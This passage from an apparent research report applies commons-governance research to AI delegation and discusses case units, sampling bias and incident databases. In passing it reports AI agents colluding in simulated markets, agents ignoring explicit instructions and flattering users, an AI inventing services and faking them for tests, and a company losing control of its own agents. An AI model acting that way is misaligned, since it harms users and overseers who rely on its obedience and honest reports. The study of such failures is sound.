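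Irrigation systems and forests each had two successful combinations of principles, one with everything except nested layers and the other with everything except collective choice. Fisheries had only one, which contained all eleven principles. But coders knew whether monitors were accountable in only seven fisheries, so at most seven can have had complete records. When Baggio and colleagues plotted all 20 fisheries, the successful ones seemed to need fewer principles together than irrigation systems did. The eleven-principle result probably reflects which fisheries had complete records.

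The pattern is clearer among the failures, which typically lacked rules that fit local conditions, benefits in proportion to contributions, accountable monitors and graduated sanctions. Whatever the resource, local fit and proportional benefits often occurred together in successes and very rarely in failures. Baggio and colleagues call this pair the "linchpin".

Among the other principles, monitoring seemed to matter more for forests and irrigation canals, and clear user boundaries for fish that move over long distances. A farmer at the end of a canal can simply look upstream to see why no water has arrived. Fishers on the open sea cannot easily watch one another, so it matters more to settle who may fish. This is plausible, but the categories are broad. The analysis puts oyster beds and tuna fleets in the same group, even though oysters do not move.

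The exact combinations also changed when the team coded every blank as absent or every blank as present, so they are a poor basis for advice. The general pattern, that successes tend to have many principles and failures tend to lack local fit and proportional benefits, is more believable. But it doesn't independently confirm Cox and colleagues' findings, because the 69 cases came from their collection.

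### Fifty irrigation villages in South India

*Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India* (Vallury, Shin and colleagues, 2022) uses new data from 50 villages instead of recoding old studies. The researchers worked with the Foundation for Ecological Security, a non-profit that helps local associations write rules for shared water. The foundation's staff read each village's rules, usually 25 to 40 pages, and often its meeting minutes. They then interviewed the association's committee and held separate discussions with men and women who farmed but were not on the committee. These conversations corrected mistakes in the records and showed how much ordinary villagers knew about the rules.

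The number of principles again rose with success, though less steeply. The 37 villages with high success had an average of 7.9 principles, the seven with moderate success 6.5, and the six with low success 5.7. The smaller gap may reflect the choice of villages. All of them kept written rules and had help from the same organisation, so even the unsuccessful ones had more principles than the failures in the older cases. Only three villages had accountable monitors, possibly because the organisation did some of the supervising. The team left that principle out of its QCA.

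Vallury and colleagues used a version of QCA that gives each village a degree of success between 0 and 1. Their basic analysis found one successful combination, which included all ten remaining principles except the right to organise. Its consistency was 0.838 and its coverage 0.387. Because 37 of the 50 villages had high success scores, picking villages at random might have given a consistency almost as high. The low coverage means that most of the success in the sample lay outside the combination.

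When the team allowed for the number of households, villages with few households could succeed with either graduated sanctions or the right to organise, alongside eight other principles. The combination that went with success at any size included both. The team concludes that those eight principles are necessary because they appear in every combination. This doesn't follow, because the combinations in that analysis together covered 0.449 of the success, and a principle they share may be missing from villages that succeeded in other ways. A direct test would be to count how many of the successful villages had each principle, as with the 11 of 12 villages in the example above.

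The fieldwork also provides weak evidence against the "linchpin" result. Local fit and proportional benefits occurred together slightly more often in villages with moderate or low success than in those with high success, but only 13 villages were in the less successful group.

The village of Nagamvaripalle suggests that good rules may not be enough. It had 35 households and all ten principles in the analysis, but was less successful than others with the same rules. It had almost 23 hectares of reservoir per household, compared with under five in the three highly successful villages that the team discusses alongside it. Its association enforced its monitoring rules but struggled to check whether farmers were doing their share of maintenance over so large an area. A software project with excellent rules might have the same trouble if two reviewers had to check the work of two hundred coding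 agents.

### Leaders, skills and national governments

Reviews that begin with a wider list of possible causes often find important ones outside Ostrom's list. *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries* (Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo, 2011) compared fisheries that communities help to manage. The University of Washington reports that 40% did well on at least six of eight outcomes, and another 25% on four or five. The features most closely associated with success included community leaders, strong social cohesion, quotas and protected areas. A quota can embody several of Ostrom's principles, but none of the eleven includes having a capable leader.

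Conservation projects that involve local people differ somewhat from commons institutions, because outside organisations often start or fund them. In *Assessing community-based conservation projects*, Brooks, Waylen and Borgerhoff Mulder (2013) coded 136 such projects in 40 countries for their effects on attitudes, behaviour, the environment and local incomes or services. Projects succeeded most often on the environment, where 58% succeeded and 25% failed. On attitudes, 41% succeeded, 24% failed and the rest had limited success. The team counted an outcome that did not change as a failure, since a project is supposed to improve something.

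Some results fit Ostrom's principles. Projects that local people had helped to start and run did better on attitudes and the environment, much as the principle of collective choice would suggest. Building local skills or institutions was associated with success on every outcome except attitudes. It is not one of Ostrom's principles, but it could be a way of making them work.

Coding from published texts can miss a project's leaders. According to the articles, only 15% of the projects had a charismatic leader, but when Brooks and colleagues sent the original authors a questionnaire, 69% of those who replied said that one had been involved. The authors had apparently not thought the leaders worth mentioning. In the statistical analysis, charismatic leaders were associated with worse economic results, which Brooks and colleagues suspect is due to this under-reporting. Someone who codes open-source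 projects from their written policies could likewise miss an energetic maintainer and credit the policy with that person's work.

*Catalyzing success in community-based conservation* (Fariss, DeMello and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 128 projects using 57 variables. More than 80% of the projects had some positive effect on people or the environment, but only 32% benefited both. The 17 best predictors of benefiting both included training and other capacity-building, more varied sources of income, and national conditions that support local governance.

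Brooks and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of national conditions once they controlled for other variables. This may be because their indicators covered the general quality of government, civil liberties, development and inequality rather than support for local governance, which is much closer to Ostrom's principle that outside authorities should accept a group's right to organise. An efficient national government can still leave villages very little to decide.

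### Why these associations do not prove cause

Forest guards show how an association can mislead. Cox and colleagues describe a study in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, that found forests in better condition where villages had hired a guard for more months. But Agrawal and Chhatre, who studied 95 community forests in India, found worse conditions where there was a guard. They concluded that villagers tended to hire guards because their forests were already in poor condition. A researcher who coded only whether a guard existed might have concluded that guards harm forests.

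Trust may also produce both the rules and the success. Singleton and Taylor argue that Ostrom's successful groups were communities of people who were vulnerable to one another, and that this explains why they could adopt and keep the principles. Harkes, who studied fisheries in Indonesia, thought that trust, legitimacy and transparency were what really held institutions together. If they are right, giving the same rules to a group of strangers might help very little.

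Success can also depend on political action. *Social movements as key actors in governing the commons* (Villamayor-Tomas and García-López, 2018) examined 81 cases in which communities joined protests or campaigns over shared resources. Many movements defended a community's rights against governments or companies. Some also made the community's decisions more democratic or created new layers of organisation. In these cases the principles resulted partly from political struggle, and a coder who recorded only the rules would miss how that struggle helped keep them in place.

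Detailed studies give some reason to think that the rules matter in themselves. In Nepal, users of the Jylachitti forest paid two guards and supervised them. At the Dhulikhel forest, local authorities paid the guards, users had no such control, and people were beginning to take too much wood. In Maharashtra, India, three communities had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some other difference between the places could still explain the results.

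The original research limits what an analyst can conclude. Brooks and colleagues rated the evidence from more than 80% of their projects as low quality, mainly because few studies had data from before a project began or compared it with similar places without one. Baggio and colleagues note that their cases are snapshots, so they could not follow what happened after a rule changed.

Publication also filters the cases, because a group that fell apart before a researcher arrived may leave no record. The 39 successes among 69 cases therefore don't mean that 57% of commons succeed. Authors may also describe a thriving community's rules more generously, and coders who already know the outcome may do the same. This could strengthen the measured association between the principles and success, even if everyone worked in good faith.

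### Small commons and large ones

Eduardo Araral argues that Ostrom's findings hold for small, local commons but that researchers should not extend them to large ones. Cox and colleagues discuss similar doubts from Fikret Berkes and Oran Young. Berkes asks whether a theory based on local cases can deal with international markets and wide political networks.

Cox and colleagues admit that they had no large systems to test whether the principles apply at that scale. They think that fair shares of costs and benefits, ways to settle conflicts, participation in decisions and nested layers could still be useful at a higher level, though they don't claim that communities can solve large environmental problems alone. *Past management affects success of current joint forestry management institutions in Tajikistan* likewise treats the principles as a tool for communities, and mentions that Lacroix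 and Richards have proposed changes for larger systems. Villamayor-Tomas and García-López still listed the question as open in 2018. *Explaining long-term outcome trajectories in social–ecological systems* cites more recent research that tests how the principles scale.

Another reply to Araral's objection is that Ostrom, as Sarker and Blomquist describe her work, was exploring self-government as a third alternative to state control and private property. Such an alternative can be valuable without working everywhere, so the objection is a sound warning against applying her results to the whole world, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from villages.

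Many AI delegation settings are small if one counts only people. The villages that Vallury and colleagues studied had 15 to 856 households, and the imaginary software project with two hundred contributors fits within that range. But villages have other features that may help them cooperate. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* suggests that boundaries work partly because they give people a sense of belonging to a group, and that members must know one another to decide who belongs. Contributors who use pseudonyms and submit one change each may never develop that sense of belonging.

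Ties to the outside world can also weaken cooperation. Cox and colleagues cite Bardhan's finding that irrigation communities with closer links to towns and markets generally cooperated less, and other studies in which people's dependence on a resource helped keep its institutions strong. *Enabling conditions for conservation on Indigenous and community lands* found that 90 of 182 papers mentioned law and policy among the conditions for success. Communities have little control over either, just as a software project has no control over the price of a coding agent. If an AI company halves that price, thousands of projects may receive more requests in the same week, however carefully each has written its rules.

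## Deciding what counts as one case of AI delegation

A price cut of that kind would affect one product, thousands of projects and a whole industry, and a researcher could treat any of these as a case. Some units are too small or too large to show a group losing control of something it shares. A case also covers a stated period, so the people building a database have to decide when each case starts and ends as well as whom it includes.

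### From a single product to a whole sector

Products are the easiest unit to document. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes 30 widely used agent products under six headings, including safety, and autonomy and control. Such a record is useful for comparing what products let their users do. But the same product can serve thousands of groups, which fare very differently. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* covers 10,000 popular code repositories, and maintainers had flagged pull requests as slop in only 76 of them. Two repositories accounted for 42% of the flagged requests, while half of the 76 had fewer than five each. Some of this unevenness must come from labelling habits, since a project that never uses the word "slop" would appear to have none. Even so, a database of products would record none of the differences between projects.

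One user's agent is a more precise unit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) defines it as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness (the prompts, memory, tools and credentials around the model), E is the environment the agent acts in, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. This unit works well for studying whether one person controls one agent, but it leaves out the effects that many such pairs have on one another. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes such effects on the security mailing list of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs, until the list became "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development. A study of any one of those users might have found that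 the agent followed instructions and the report was accurate, and missed the duplication.

Treating a team or organisation as one case includes the other people involved. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes studying the "human-agent workflow", which includes the roles of people and agents, their tools and records, and how someone is held accountable. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) argues that studying one person with one AI system can miss feedback and negative effects on others that appear only in teams and firms. This unit works well when everyone involved has the same employer, unless that employer is a large firm whose departments have little in common. It works badly for open-source contributors, who may belong to no common organisation.

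Researchers can also study online communities. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares how people discuss oversight in two Reddit forums, one about running AI agents and the other about agents' social interactions. Forums may show that people are worried about control before anyone has written a rule. But two members who run agents on their own laptops may share only an interest, and what they write about control may differ from what they do.

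A whole sector, such as software or higher education, is the right level for studying prices, laws and career incentives, which no single group controls. But there are few sectors to compare, and each contains groups with opposite rules. The design principles may also work differently at that scale. In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) compared five very large cases, including the Rhine and the ozone layer. They found support for clear boundaries, monitoring and sanctions, but not for the right to organise or for monitors who answer to users. Five cases can only suggest hypotheses, but the possibility that the principles work differently at that scale is reason enough to analyse sectors and small groups separately.

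### The delegation setting and its linked records

The delegation setting is a better main unit because its boundary follows what people share. If three departments of a firm send AI-drafted contracts to the same two lawyers, they form one setting. Two other departments that share nothing don't form a setting together, even though they have the same employer. Coders can then record how much control each member has over their own AI system and how much the group has over what it shares. The main drawback is that coders have to draw the boundary themselves, whereas a product or a firm already has a name and an owner.

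Members of a setting do not have to know one another, just as in the CPR project's subgroups. SESMAD also treats the people who catch bluefin tuna in the Atlantic as one group, although they may rarely interact.

Facts about products and sectors should go into linked records. SESMAD has one table for cases and another for their components, such as groups, rules and resources. A third table links the two, so a case can have several components and share them with other cases. In a database of AI delegation, a coding agent would have one record with its dated prices and default permissions, linked to every setting whose members use it. If the price fell, a researcher would update that record once and could then look up every affected setting. The sector can be a label, as it is in SESMAD.

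SESMAD also requires each record of a group's governance to name exactly one shared resource. This rule would help in coding a project that is short of both reviewers' time and computing power for automatic tests. The project may track its computing bill closely but not its reviewers' hours. With a separate record for each resource in the same case, a coder could describe the monitoring of both accurately instead of choosing one answer for the two.

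### A five-part test

A coder can decide whether something is a delegation setting by answering five questions:

1. *Who delegates?* There must be at least two people or organisations, each able to instruct and stop their own AI systems. The agents themselves don't count as members. Törnberg points out that agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, and therefore places accountability with the people or organisations that operate them. Someone who runs forty agents is still one delegator.
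2. *What do they delegate?* The coder should name a task, such as writing code changes or marking essays. "Using AI" is too vague.
3. *To which systems?* The coder should record the model, the tools it can use, and what it may do without approval. Often this will be impossible. Authors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the flagged requests in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, so the codebook should accept "unidentified coding agent" if the coder has other evidence that people used one.
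4. *Under which rules?* Unwritten rules count. So does a complete absence of limits, provided that the coder has evidence of it, because a database of groups with AI policies would have no groups without them for comparison.
5. *What does the group share that could be worn down?* At least two of the delegators must depend on it, and their own delegation must be able to damage it noticeably during the period of the case.

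Without the last condition, almost any group would qualify, since nearly all groups share something. Forty programmers all depend on the electricity grid, for example, but their agents are not going to exhaust it.

People affected by an AI delegation may not have delegated anything themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* keeps affected people separate from the delegating user because they need their own ways to learn what is happening, object to it and obtain a remedy. The database should therefore have a separate entry for them. In software cases, this entry should describe roles, since the same developer may submit a change and later review someone else's.

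### When one case ends and another begins

Every case needs start and end dates. If the rules or the AI systems change substantially, the coder should close the case and open a new one. Fleischman and colleagues divided their large cases into dated "snapshots" in this way. For Indonesia's forests, one snapshot covers President Suharto's rule from 1965 to 1998, and the next begins with the change to democratic government.

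Gradual changes are harder to date. Atlantic tuna fisheries began using storage pens in the mid-1990s, and the pens expanded tenfold between 1997 and 2003. For the eastern tuna stock, the researchers coded 1985–1995 and 2003–2007 and left out the years between. The western stock had no comparable change, so they coded 1985–2007 as a single snapshot. Leaving out a transition loses information, but it avoids coding a mixture of two systems as one.

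For AI delegation, a rule change could count as substantial if it alters who may delegate, what they may delegate, or what happens to people who break the rules. Improved wording alone would not count. A change of system could count if agents begin to do something that previously required a person, such as submitting changes without approval. A new model version would usually not be enough, because companies release new versions so often that many cases would last only weeks. A change in the harness might be enough even if the model stayed the same.

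Coders should choose these dates without looking at the outcome. If they opened a new case whenever a project got into trouble, the earlier case would always look like a success because it would end before the trouble began. They should also give all the cases from one setting a common identifier, because two periods of one project are not independent in the way that two projects are. The identifier has to stay the same when a project is renamed. The slop study's initial list of repositories was only a few months old, yet 305 had already been renamed and 25 were no longer available.

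A setting can also be split too finely. *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* reports that dividing some places into separate periods made it harder to study whether success lasted. Requiring each case to cover a minimum period, perhaps three months, would give a rule's effects some time to appear. Rules that ended sooner would still need to be recorded somewhere, or the database would contain only the stable ones.

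The same article reports that when Baggio's team at Arizona State University recoded the cases of Cox and colleagues, it could not find in the Cox article the criteria used to divide long regional studies into cases. A case might be a single paragraph in a longer document or sentences about one place scattered throughout the text. Some cases had enough information about the users but too little about the resource, or the reverse, so it was difficult to say whether the case was a success. Others described one or two design principles in detail and left out the rest.

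The Arizona State team considered applying its own screening rules but kept the earlier cases because it wanted to replicate the earlier findings, and so had to accept their gaps. Some gaps would have existed anyway because the original authors hadn't studied everything, but the team thought the way the texts had been divided contributed to them. It recommends defining and reporting the criteria before coding starts. For AI delegation, each case could begin with a short note listing its dates, the documents and discussion threads it includes, and the reasons for starting and stopping there. A later team that disagreed could then move the boundary without guessing where it had been.

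### Is AI delegation a commons at all?

The main objection to this scheme is that many uses of AI involve no common-pool resource and take place inside one firm, whose managers can simply give orders. If so, principles drawn from fishing villages may have little relevance to those uses.

A privately owned resource can still be a common-pool resource. Ostrom includes corporate treasuries among her examples. A firm can keep outsiders away from its budget, but what one department spends is no longer available to the others. Reviewers' time inside a firm is similar. Baltes and colleagues argue that orders to use AI and rewards for producing more increase the number of changes to review but not the number of reviewers.

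The power to make rules is a more important difference. Garrido-Merchán considers collective choice the principle that most sharply separates a commons from a firm, which is a good reason to record who makes the rules in each case. Firms still belong in the database, because commons researchers learned a great deal by comparing canals run by farmers with canals run by the government. Ostrom also notes that the agency that owned and operated a canal did not always govern it. Similarly, a manager who signs an AI policy may have little influence over what a team does.

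A firm whose director can stop every agent with one message has a safeguard that an open-source project lacks, so coders should record whether any single authority has this power. The power often does not extend beyond the firm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds the interacting agents, partly to help organisations recognise where they depend on agreements and infrastructure they do not control.

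The other half of the objection, that there may be no common-pool resource, is often correct. The database should therefore distinguish groups that share something depletable from groups that share only a decision or a rule.

Depletable resources include review time, computing power, and online services that limit how many requests they accept. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes an experiment with a resource of this kind, a common energy reserve where what one AI agent takes now affects what is available later. Agents can also store energy privately, reduce their own demand, and add to the reserve. Each agent's goal is to keep its own electricity supply running, and none has an instruction to protect the reserve.

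Codebases and public databases need more care, because copying them does not deplete them. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on Hess and Ostrom, identifies the scarce resource as the work of curating, documenting and hosting them. A codebase can also deteriorate when people merge changes without checking them. One developer quoted by Baltes and colleagues described an AI system that invented external services and then wrote imitations of them for testing. A coder should therefore name the maintainers' time or the quality of the code as the shared resource, rather than just "the codebase". Settings with a depletable resource should form the core of the database, because the evidence for the design principles comes from such resources.

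A hiring panel shares a decision but may have no shared resource to deplete. Suppose each of its five members asks an AI system to read the applications. One member's use leaves no less for the others, but if all five use the same model, they may repeat the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation. Törnberg warns of this with agents that seem independent but share a model or training data. Any member could go back to reading the applications without AI, but the panel would still have lost most of the benefit of having five readers.

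*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI agents in simulated markets divided up products or reduced competition without being told to, even though each pursued its assigned goal. Sellers who use such agents to set prices on one online marketplace share its rules, while the harm falls mainly on buyers. Settings that share only a decision or a rule belong in the database, but researchers should analyse them separately from those with a depletable resource. The principle of clear resource boundaries has no obvious meaning for a hiring panel, for example, so a coder should enter "not applicable" rather than 0, which would wrongly suggest that the panel had failed to do something.

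Groups whose members share nothing relevant do not count as delegation settings. A hundred freelance translators who each use AI for their own clients might be one example. Such groups are still useful as comparisons. If the translators find it as hard to stop delegating as contributors to a common project do, sharing a resource is probably not what makes stopping difficult.

### Three candidates

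The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026 because plausible but unfounded AI-generated reports were taking up too much of its reviewers' time. In the table below, curl and the OpenAI test are real cases. The firm's team is imaginary, but its workload comes from a real team described by Baltes and colleagues, in which six reviewers had to review 30 pull requests a day.

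| Question | curl's reward scheme | A software team in a firm | OpenAI's cybersecurity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who delegates? | People who report security flaws | The team's developers | One company |
| What do they delegate? | Finding flaws and writing reports | Writing code changes | Cybersecurity tasks |
| To which systems? | Various AI tools, often unidentified | A coding agent supplied by the firm | About 1,200 agents |
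| Under which rules? | The terms of the reward scheme | The team's review rules and the firm's AI policy | The company's rules for the test, including isolation |
| What do the delegators share? | The time of curl's reviewers | The time of six reviewers | Nothing, since there is only one delegator |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The curl case ends when the reward scheme closes, and another can begin afterwards. By October 2026, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg reported that reports of invented flaws had largely disappeared. Many accurate reports written with AI still arrived, often hundreds of lines long. The reports may have improved because the reward was gone, AI tools had become better, or both. A coder who can't date the improvement could leave out some months after January, as the tuna researchers left out the period when storage pens were spreading.

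The firm's team passes the test even though everyone has the same employer, because each developer decides how many requests to send. If each review takes half an hour, 30 requests a day take each of the six reviewers two and a half hours. If one manager assigned all the work to the agents, there would be a single delegator and the team would fail the test.

The OpenAI test does not qualify as a case for that reason, although it involved far more coordination than most software projects. Törnberg reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided tasks among themselves. One company ran all the agents, so it lost control of its own agents. The test would be a useful comparison case for the database, because the same kind of harm could arise among agents that belong to hundreds of people, each able to switch off only their own.

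## Finding cases and avoiding a biased sample

Curl's reward scheme and OpenAI's cybersecurity test were easy to find because each went wrong in public. Projects with similar rules and no trouble are much harder to find, yet researchers need them to learn whether the rules made a difference. A sample has selection bias when a case's chance of entering it depends on the outcome researchers want to explain. No ready-made list of delegation settings exists, so a team would have to start from lists of other things, such as products, harms and written rules, each of which leaves out different settings.

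### Product indexes

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* used AI search tools to find 95 candidate products and kept 30. To count as an agent, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through several steps, change things on a computer instead of only talking, and cope with loosely described tasks. It also needed one sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches, 20,000 stars on GitHub (users' bookmarks) or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills, and suitable for general work.

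These rules suit a catalogue of influential products, but they exclude much of what a delegation database needs. They exclude agents that a firm builds for its own staff, because those aren't publicly available. They also exclude coding-only tools such as GitHub Copilot, because those aren't general-purpose, though Claude Code qualifies because it can do other kinds of work through code. If a project's contributors mostly use Copilot, the people coding the case will have to write the product record themselves.

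The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems and had a response rate of 36%. The researchers attribute the fall to their narrower inclusion rules, because the earlier edition included academic groups, which replied more often. The entries described products that companies want people to buy, and a firm will probably be less willing to discuss how its own staff lost control of a review queue.

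The index can still help with the linked product records. For example, the researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but found none for four others that act autonomously. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all the agents at once. These details would help a coder decide whether each member of a group can stop their own system.

### Incident databases

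Incident databases select cases by harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit organisation, had numbered its incidents up to 1828 by mid-November 2026. Volunteers send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. The archive's contents therefore depend a good deal on what those contributors happen to read.

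The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects news automatically. Language models sort the stories into incidents, which involve actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. By early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined. This larger total doesn't mean that the monitor found ten times as much harm, because it includes hazards and counts some events more than once. One hazard was an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction, and two entries dated 4 December covered the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

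Combining databases gives more entries but not necessarily better coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, AIAAIC, all about incidents that reached the news media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents and that different databases may record related events separately. It also warns that harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. The slow exhaustion of a project's reviewers is a harm of this kind.

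Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record, and pass the record on. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definitions. If four in five harms passed each filter, only about a quarter would pass all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

Some groups pass through the filters more easily than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, says that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents that the AI Incident Database had missed. The database gained 109 records in the three months to April 2026, partly through such searches, and Atherton counted 148 more in the following three months. These totals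 don't show whether harm increased.

Incidents inside organisations are even harder to find. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse reports that developers do not share. EU law requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities have no duty to combine or publish those reports.

The AI Incident Database also leaves out many events in which a safeguard worked. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts moving dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, editors usually don't record it. By the same reasoning, a project whose automatic limit stopped a flood of AI-written requests would probably have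 no entry, although researchers need such cases to study limits.

### What users report about their agents

People who use agents often write online about their successes as well as their failures. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They collected 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments from January to April 2026. After language models picked out first-person accounts and coded what each writer cared about and whether the writer got it, 73,093 posts remained for the main analysis.

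Writers got what they cared about in 54.6% of these posts. They were usually satisfied with what the agent delivered, but mostly dissatisfied when they described supervising it. Satisfaction was lowest, at 35.3%, in posts about what the agent consumed and cost. One user discovered they had been paying for 48 checks a day to see whether anything was scheduled.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) covers only failures. From 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities, a language model identified 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. The team sorted these failures into 23 categories. The most common was an agent that kept running without making progress, followed by one that ignored an explicit instruction. The identified posts were less than 3% of the total, but this isn't a failure rate, because nobody knows how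 many tasks the writers had delegated. The model also missed about a third of the failures in a check against human coders.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants read short scenarios instead, each category matched at least one participant's experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter their users had experienced this, although none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to the share of participants who had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03).

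Interviewers for a delegation database should therefore describe concrete failures instead of asking whether anything has gone wrong. They may still miss some of the worst failures, since participants expected the most serious kinds to be the hardest to notice.

Both studies code posts, so neither collection is a sample of delegation settings. One person can write many posts, and a post seldom shows whether its writer shares anything with other users. Researchers could use the posts to find groups worth contacting and to write better interview questions.

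### Registers, repositories and fieldwork

Some governments, including those of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, publish registers of algorithms that public bodies use. A register can include tools that have never caused trouble, which is an advantage over an incident database. But its entries describe official tools, and several offices may use the same tool while sharing different things. A register is also unlikely to cover chatbots that officials use on their own initiative. It is therefore better for choosing agencies to approach than for supplying finished cases.

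Open-source repositories have the fullest public records, and most of them have never made the news, but the way researchers search them can bias the sample. Searching for AI policies finds only projects that wrote one, and searching for requests labelled "slop" finds only projects that had trouble and used that word. Searching for changes that carry an AI label can miss unlabelled ones, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented default of disclosing AI use for 21 of its 30 agents. A search limited to popular repositories would also miss small projects, and a project with two maintainers may run out of time sooner even if it receives fewer requests.

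Fieldwork inside organisations can uncover unwritten rules, unofficial AI use and problems fixed before they became incidents. But it is slow, and organisations choose whom to let in. A firm that has just had an embarrassing failure has good reason to refuse, and one that agrees may introduce the researchers to its best-run team. Fieldwork can therefore miss the kinds of problems that make up nearly all of an incident database.

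### Why records of harm cannot test a rule

Suppose that 90 of 100 recorded failures happened in groups that set no limit on requests from agents. This is evidence for a limit only if fewer than 90% of all groups have none, and one cannot learn that percentage from incident records, which contain only failures.

Monitoring can also bias the sample, because groups that look for harm find more of it. In 2026 Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned that a radiology research project had used patient data in an unauthorised way, reportedly in AI tools, and told its patients. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the case. A hospital where nobody noticed the same thing would have no entry and would look safer.

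In the imaginary figures below, each setting has at most one harm.

| | Monitored settings | Unmonitored settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of settings | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harms that happened | 10 | 10 |
| Harms that someone recorded | 9 | 2 |
| True rate | 1% | 5% |
| Recorded rate | 0.9% | 1% |

A researcher who had only the incident records would see 11 harms, nine of them in monitored settings, and might conclude that monitoring is useless or even dangerous. Knowing the number of settings helps, because the researcher can then calculate rates, but the recorded rates are still almost equal, while harm is actually five times as common without monitoring. If just one of the two recorded harms in unmonitored settings had gone unnoticed, the recorded rate there would be 0.5%, and monitoring would seem to nearly double the risk.

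The remaining error comes from detection, because 90% of the harms in monitored settings were recorded but only 20% in the others. Dividing each recorded rate by the share of harms recorded gives the true rates, which are 0.9% ÷ 0.9 = 1% in monitored settings and 1% ÷ 0.2 = 5% in the others. A real team won't know these shares and can't work them out from the records alone, so it has to look for unrecorded harms.

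*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes similar distortions over time. Companies that invest more in detection disclose more incidents, and public interest in AI leads to more news reports. As AI becomes routine, each incident may attract less coverage, which would lower the counts.

### Estimating exposure as well as harm

Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people or settings, in which a harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate exposure separately from harm. An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity that exposes it to harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe. For AI delegation, one might ask, "Among software projects that accept changes from coding agents, how many per quarter left half their requests unanswered for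 a month?"

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two successive periods and grades the evidence in four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as compulsory crash reports do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts cannot agree or the top of their range is more than a hundred times the bottom.

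We should be only as confident in the result as we are in the weaker of the two estimates. Abstaining from a classification is useful because it keeps readers from mistaking missing data for an absence of harm. Mengesha and colleagues left two of their own questions, on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, unclassified.

If the estimates are good enough, the analyst compares the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. The result is "Escalating" if both rise, "Receding" if both fall, "Mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per unit of exposure falls, and "Concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per unit of exposure rises.

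Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A reply counted as harmful if it encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No direct measurement was available, so the team relied on second-tier evidence. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied this share to the estimated number of American users of all the main chatbots. It used other OpenAI figures to estimate that about 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

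| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% |

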